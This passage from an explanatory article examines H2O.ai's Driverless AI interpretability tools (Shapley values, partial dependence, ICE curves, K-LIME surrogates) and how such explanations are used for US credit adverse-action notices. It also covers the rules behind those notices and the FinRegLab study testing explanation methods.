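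For a global explanation, the program averages the absolute values of each feature's Shapley values over all rows. Until April 2019 it averaged the signed values, so a feature that raised half the predictions by 1 and lowered the other half by 1 would have scored zero.

### Partial dependence and ICE curves

Partial dependence is a model's average prediction when one feature is set to a chosen value in every row. Hall and colleagues write it as

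PD(xⱼ) = (1/N) Σ g(xⱼ, x₍₋ⱼ₎⁽ⁱ⁾)

where N is the number of rows and x₍₋ⱼ₎⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for everything in row i except feature j. To draw the curve for credit limit, the program gives every customer a limit of 10,000, averages the predictions, then does the same for 114,200, and so on up to 947,900. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve goes through the same values for one customer and skips the averaging.

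The average can hide what happens to individuals. Suppose a model treats two equally large groups of borrowers in opposite ways:

| Loan length | Predicted risk, group 1 | Predicted risk, group 2 | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 years | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 years | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A longer loan doubles the predicted risk for one group and halves it for the other. The partial dependence curve is flat because it averages these opposing effects, but the ICE curves show both.

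Driverless AI also draws a band of one standard deviation around the average. Hall and colleagues take a wide band as a hint of interactions, but it isn't a reliable one. If lenders offered only one-year and five-year loans, the chart would show 0.30 with a band of 0.10 at both lengths. It would look the same if loan length had no effect and the two groups had risks of 0.20 and 0.40. According to the *Change Log*, H2O.ai added ICE curves for customers at every tenth of the range of predictions in January 2024, and a version of partial dependence for two features at once. Both make such cases easier to find without picking customers by hand.

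ICE curves can also be used to check monotonicity constraints, which may not hold for the original columns. An ICE curve varies an original column and sends the result through the whole pipeline, so a curve that rises and then falls shows that predictions are not monotonic in that column despite the constraint.

*On the Art and Science* warns that partial dependence can mislead when features are strongly correlated, and suggests plotting ICE curves beside it. ICE curves help reveal interactions, but they are computed from the same unrealistic rows as partial dependence. If the program sets credit history to 30 years for a customer aged 20, both curves include a prediction for somebody who can't exist. The paper also suggests a histogram of the feature to show where data are sparse, but this doesn't reveal rare combinations, since 30-year histories and 20-year-old customers may each be common.

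Partial dependence curves also don't show what would happen if somebody changed the feature in real life. In the credit card example, predicted risk falls as the credit limit rises, and Hall and colleagues write that this should bolster trust in the model because it fits normal lending practice. The pattern does fit, but probably because lenders had already given high limits to people they considered safe. Raising a risky customer's limit would not make that customer safer. *On the Art and Science* later added that a real credit model would be unlikely to use the limit at all, since it could leak the target. The curve's fit with lending practice was therefore not evidence that the feature belonged in the model.

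Shapley values have the same limitation. In the two-feature case, A's value is 0.30, but taking A away from the full model lowers the prediction by 0.40. Neither number measures how much the applicant's real risk would fall if A changed. This matters less for a lender that only has to explain its own decision, because the decision followed from the model whether or not the model reflected the real causes. It becomes a serious problem when the lender uses the reasons to give advice.

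### Which charts show the model itself

The booklet defines partial dependence on g, but early versions of Driverless AI plotted it from a surrogate. In the *Interpreting a Model* chapters for versions 1.2.2 and 1.6, the only partial dependence plot is under the random forest surrogate. H2O.ai added partial dependence plots for the Driverless AI model to the interface in July 2019. In version 1.9.3, the summary dashboard's partial dependence and feature importance plots still came from the random forest surrogate.

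Version 1.10 splits the dashboard into two tabs. The "DAI Model" tab has Shapley values for transformed and original features and partial dependence for the model itself. The "Surrogate Models" tab has K-LIME, the decision tree, and the random forest's feature importance and partial dependence plots. Users of older versions need to check which model a partial dependence curve describes. The original-feature Shapley plots on the "DAI Model" tab still divide each transformed feature's Shapley value equally among the original features used to create it.

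### How Hall came to prefer Shapley values

Patrick Hall's booklet on the module relies on K-LIME for reason codes and does not list Shapley values among its methods, even in the June 2026 edition. *On the Art and Science*, which Hall wrote alone and revised for a 2019 workshop, recommends Shapley values for tree models, "perhaps even in regulated applications" that require reason codes.

Hall's evidence was a simulation with a known formula. Four features determined a yes-or-no outcome, eight were noise, and about 15% of the outcomes were deliberately wrong. Hall trained a boosted model and explained three of its predictions with both LIME and Shapley values:

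| Prediction explained | Boosted model | LIME's surrogate | R² of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10th percentile) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| High (90th percentile) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

For the high prediction, LIME ranked a noise feature as the largest contributor, but the feature's Shapley value was small. For the median prediction, both methods gave that noise feature a fairly large role. Hall concluded that the boosted model itself was probably relying on it too much. If so, the Shapley values accurately reflected the model's mistaken reliance on noise.

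Three predictions from one simulation are too few to show which method is better in general, and Hall tested ordinary LIME, not K-LIME. The stronger argument for Shapley values is that they divide up the tree model's own prediction, not a surrogate's.

Hall then applied them to the credit card records, using a monotonic boosting model trained on the original columns, so the even split was not needed. For a customer at the 90th percentile of risk, the top three reasons were ones an applicant could understand: the latest payment was two months late, the fourth most recent payment was also two months late, and the customer paid nothing in the third most recent month.

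By 2020 Hall was an adviser to H2O.ai and worked at bnh.ai. On a panel about fair lending that year, Hall called Shapley values imperfect but the best choice for explaining individual predictions, especially from tree models in high-stakes uses. Hall also said that using a traditional black-box model on tabular data was becoming questionable. This view is much closer to Rudin's position than the 2017 booklet's defense of approximate explanations of complex models.

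## Selling explanations to regulated firms, and how such explanations test

H2O.ai pitched the MLI module to banks, insurers and other firms that must justify their models to regulators and customers. In January 2018 the company promised "plain English explanations with reason codes" in a product sheet called *Driverless AI*. It listed "full interpretability of models for regulated industries" among the benefits in a second sheet, *Machine Learning Interpretability*.

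H2O.ai opened the second sheet more cautiously, writing only that the reason codes "may be appropriate for use in regulated industry". In the booklet on the module, Hall and colleagues state that Driverless AI by default trains the class of model that is typically the least transparent and accountable. A bank that bought the program for "full interpretability" would have had to change the default settings to come close to it.

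Two customers quoted in the May 2018 press release *Healthcare, Insurance and Retail Customers Realize Benefits of Automatic Machine Learning* praised Driverless AI without mentioning its explanations. The chief executive of the startup Underwrite.ai welcomed an alternative to large, costly data science teams. A director at ArmadaHealth, which recommends doctors, said the program helped the team experiment at scale. Despite its title, the release quotes no insurer.

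The card issuer Discover came closer to an endorsement in July 2020, when it wrote *Machine Learning* with H2O.ai and the consultancy BLDS. The three firms call it a myth that machine learning creates black boxes, and say newer explanation tools have dispelled it. They also argue that machine learning models could make lending fairer, because a lender can pick the least discriminatory of many similarly accurate ones. But the paper's stated aim is to give lenders and regulators a common set of definitions, so Discover's co-authorship isn't a customer's account of using the MLI module.

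*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, written a year later by people from the same three firms and elsewhere, is more guarded. It says that explanations added after training "should never be regarded as a perfect view" of a complex model. It also warns that retraining a model on new data can change the reasons given to the same consumer, which could even put a lender in breach of the rules. Its suggested remedies include constrained models, tests of whether explanations stay stable, and grouping correlated features.

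In March 2025 H2O.ai announced what it called the industry's first model risk management framework for generative AI, in *H2O.ai Becomes First to Bring Model Risk Management to Generative AI*. The framework, part of a separate product called Enterprise h2oGPTe, generates test questions, calibrates automatic scores against human judgement and looks for topics on which a system does badly. This can show where a chatbot fails, but it doesn't produce anything like a reason code for a loan. The release names 14 banks where H2O.ai had trained staff, including Wells Fargo and Discover, but doesn't identify them as users of the MLI module. It also quotes Agus Sudjianto, by then a senior vice president at H2O.ai. While at Wells Fargo, he and three co-authors had written the comparison that found K-LIME inadequate.

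### What US lenders have to do

A US lender that refuses credit or offers worse terms must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, its implementing Regulation B, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act impose this duty. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rules discourage listing more than four reasons, though a lender may add a fifth if the number of credit inquiries was a key factor.

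The rules let lenders choose the method. A lender may, for example, compare the applicant with the average applicant or with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. The comparison group can change which reason comes first, so two lenders could give the same person different main reasons and both comply.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, addressed complex models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to Blattner and colleagues, the circular reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of their method for producing notices, especially if the method approximates the model. That would cover a surrogate such as K-LIME. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, so lenders can no longer cite it as current guidance. The withdrawal did not repeal the statutes or Regulation B, and a lender whose tool picks the wrong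 features would still be sending applicants the wrong reasons.

Banks also validate their models, checking whether a model performs as expected and where it fails. The main guidance on this was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from 2011, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, joined in the change.

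The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The guidance gives explanation tools a modest role: it suggests that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical where a model's theoretical construction is hard to evaluate.

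It also leaves out generative AI, the subject of H2O.ai's 2025 announcement, because the technology is changing quickly. Banks have to work out suitable controls for it themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which Blattner and colleagues had cited for the expectation that every relationship in a lending model be intuitive and defensible.

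### From a feature to a reason

A reason code from Driverless AI names a column in the data, such as PAY_0 in the credit card data. The program can write the reason code as an English sentence, but an applicant would not know what PAY_0 is. The lender has to map the features to reasons a consumer can understand, such as "Length of employment" or "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", two of the samples in Regulation B. It also has to add any reasons from outside the model, such as a rule against lending to people with a bankruptcy on record.

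The way a lender translates a model's columns into reasons can change which reason comes first. Suppose low income adds 0.06 to an applicant's predicted risk, and three columns on late payments add 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. Income is the main reason if the lender ranks the columns before translating them, but late payments become the main reason if it first adds up their columns, which total 0.10. Adding first is usually better, because the applicant's main reason should not depend on whether the model's designer split the payment record into three columns or ten.

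Few of the companies that Blattner and colleagues studied offered this mapping to their clients. Lenders generally do it themselves, using both automation and judgement. An accurate list of features, which is the part that independent researchers have tested, is therefore only the first step in producing an adverse action notice.

### The FinRegLab study

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford and updated the results in July 2023. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The team used credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. Its models predicted whether an applicant would seriously default on a card within two years of opening it.

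The team built two simple models on 44 features, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and two complex ones on all 652 features, a boosted tree model and a larger neural network. The complex models were more accurate, with AUCs of 0.871 and 0.860 against 0.820 and 0.802. This is some evidence against Rudin's view that readable models lose no accuracy, but the simple models were fairly basic. Four of the companies supplied six models of their own, including a boosted model with monotonicity constraints and an ensemble of GLMs. All six had AUCs between 0.844 and 0.871, so the constrained model scored at most 0.027 below the best.

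For the main test, the team randomly drew 3,000 applicants whose default risk was above 10% according to the boosted model, and treated them as refused. Five companies named the four features they held most responsible for each refusal. The researchers added four versions of free tools, for nine entries in all. Four entries chose the features with the largest positive values from SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values. Two ranked SHAP values by absolute size, and three used LIME.

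Nobody could check the drivers against a known right answer, so the team devised two indirect tests.

In the nearest-neighbour test, the researchers looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four drivers. If the drivers account for the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. In the perturbation test, they changed the four drivers in the applicant's favour, within the range of values in the data, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They repeated both tests with four randomly chosen features.

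The two tests detect different mistakes. Suppose a tool attributes a refusal to annual income when the model uses only monthly income. Neighbours with the same annual income would mostly have the same monthly income, so the model would refuse them too, and the tool would pass the neighbour test. But it would fail the perturbation test, because changing annual income alone would not change the prediction.

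These are the average results:

| Drivers chosen by | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Approved after changes, complex models | Approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

A low figure is better in the neighbour columns and a high one in the others. On the complex models, the four entries based on positive SHAP values were clearly best. Between 3% and 6% of their neighbours were approved, compared with 20% to 42% for LIME. Changing their drivers cut the predicted risk by an average of 4 percentage points, while changing LIME's drivers raised it by 1 point. The positive SHAP drivers also always beat the features most closely correlated with them, so the method had identified something more specific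 than a general area of the credit file.

LIME did much better on the logistic regression, and even beat SHAP in the perturbation test. Blattner and colleagues suggest this may be because LIME approximates a model with a linear one, which suits a model that is already nearly linear. If so, LIME works best on models that lenders have the least need to explain with it, because they can read the coefficients of a logistic regression directly.

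Ranking SHAP values by absolute size also worked poorly on the complex models, where the worse of the two entries had 24% of its neighbours approved. This is probably because the ranking ignores whether a feature raises or lowers risk. If a long credit history lowers someone's risk by 0.20 and late payments raise it by 0.10, the long history ranks first among the reasons for refusal. Driverless AI's LOCO chart can lead to the same mistake because it drops the signs before ranking the features.

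Even good tools often identified different features. On the complex models, two entries based on positive SHAP values agreed on an average of 1.8 out of four drivers, and two LIME entries agreed on 0.3. Counting related features as one raised agreement to 2.25 with 14 groups, such as credit limit or severe delinquency. Agreement reached 3.1 only when the groups were as broad as "mortgage" and "credit card", and with four groups to choose from, much of it could be chance. These results only partly support Blattner and colleagues' claim that such grouping removes much of the disagreement among good tools.

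The explanations also depended on the choice of model. When the same kind of tool was used to explain the two complex models' predictions for the same applicant, only 30% of the drivers identified by positive SHAP values were common to both models. This difference is not necessarily an error, since the models may have learned different patterns. But a lender who replaces one model with another of similar accuracy may have to give the same applicant new reasons.

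The companies also tried to find each applicant a realistic path to approval within a year. For the logistic regression, they suggested an average of eight changes, which won approval for 80% of applicants. For the boosted model, they suggested an average of 62 and succeeded for 36%. One entry reached 98% on that model, but it needed an average of 235 changes per applicant, and more than a quarter of them were larger than any in the data. For about a third of applicants, the path shared no features with the drivers the same company had given for the refusal, so a correct list of reasons can still be a poor guide to getting approved.

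In the discrimination tests, some tools found features that accounted for much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups, but removing the few most important ones made the models much less accurate and barely fairer. Automated searches for fairer models did better. In the model risk tests, some tools also identified features behind changes in predictions when the team applied a model to data from another period.

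These results don't include an identifiable score for H2O.ai, because Blattner and colleagues hid the companies' identities and changed their labels between parts of the study. One company skipped the work on adverse action notices, and another looked only for paths to approval. The LIME entries used the standard method, which differs from K-LIME. The SHAP entries explained the models' own input features, so their success isn't evidence for Driverless AI's default method, which divides a transformed feature's Shapley value evenly among its original columns.

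For the kind of explanation H2O.ai sold, the study supports the cautious wording of 2018 much better than the bold claim of "full interpretability". Signed Shapley values can provide a sound basis for a notice, even for a model with 652 features. But when the team improved all four drivers identified by the best tools, only 13% of refused applicants crossed the approval threshold, so much of the decision depended on the other 648 features.

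### Documentation and the outdated booklet

The Federal Reserve's guidance also covers software that banks buy. A bank may never see a vendor's code, but sound practice still includes understanding the product's design and validating its performance. The Federal Reserve also notes that good documentation helps a bank track a model's problems and exceptions.

To help with the paperwork, Driverless AI includes AutoDoc, which drafts an editable report on a finished model, including its feature engineering and accuracy. AutoDoc saves work and is less likely than a person to leave out a setting. But under the guidance, development should begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose. The bank has to write that statement and address whether last year's borrowers resemble next year's, because the software can't determine either. The report is also a poor substitute for independent validation,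 since the same software built the model.

The vendor's own manuals also need checking. The booklet by Hall and colleagues is dated June 2026 and labeled "First Edition", with a copyright notice from 2017. It still says readers "may soon be able to train" monotonic models. H2O.ai described that feature in 2019, and Driverless AI now applies monotonicity constraints automatically at high interpretability settings.

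A validator who trusted the cover date could conclude that Driverless AI offers no such models and approve an unconstrained one for lack of an alternative. The text has been partly updated since 2017, because it includes the corrected K-LIME formula, but the new date shows only that H2O.ai reissued the booklet. A validator should work from the manual for the installed version and the settings recorded for the model itself, then use ICE curves to check whether the finished pipeline is monotonic.
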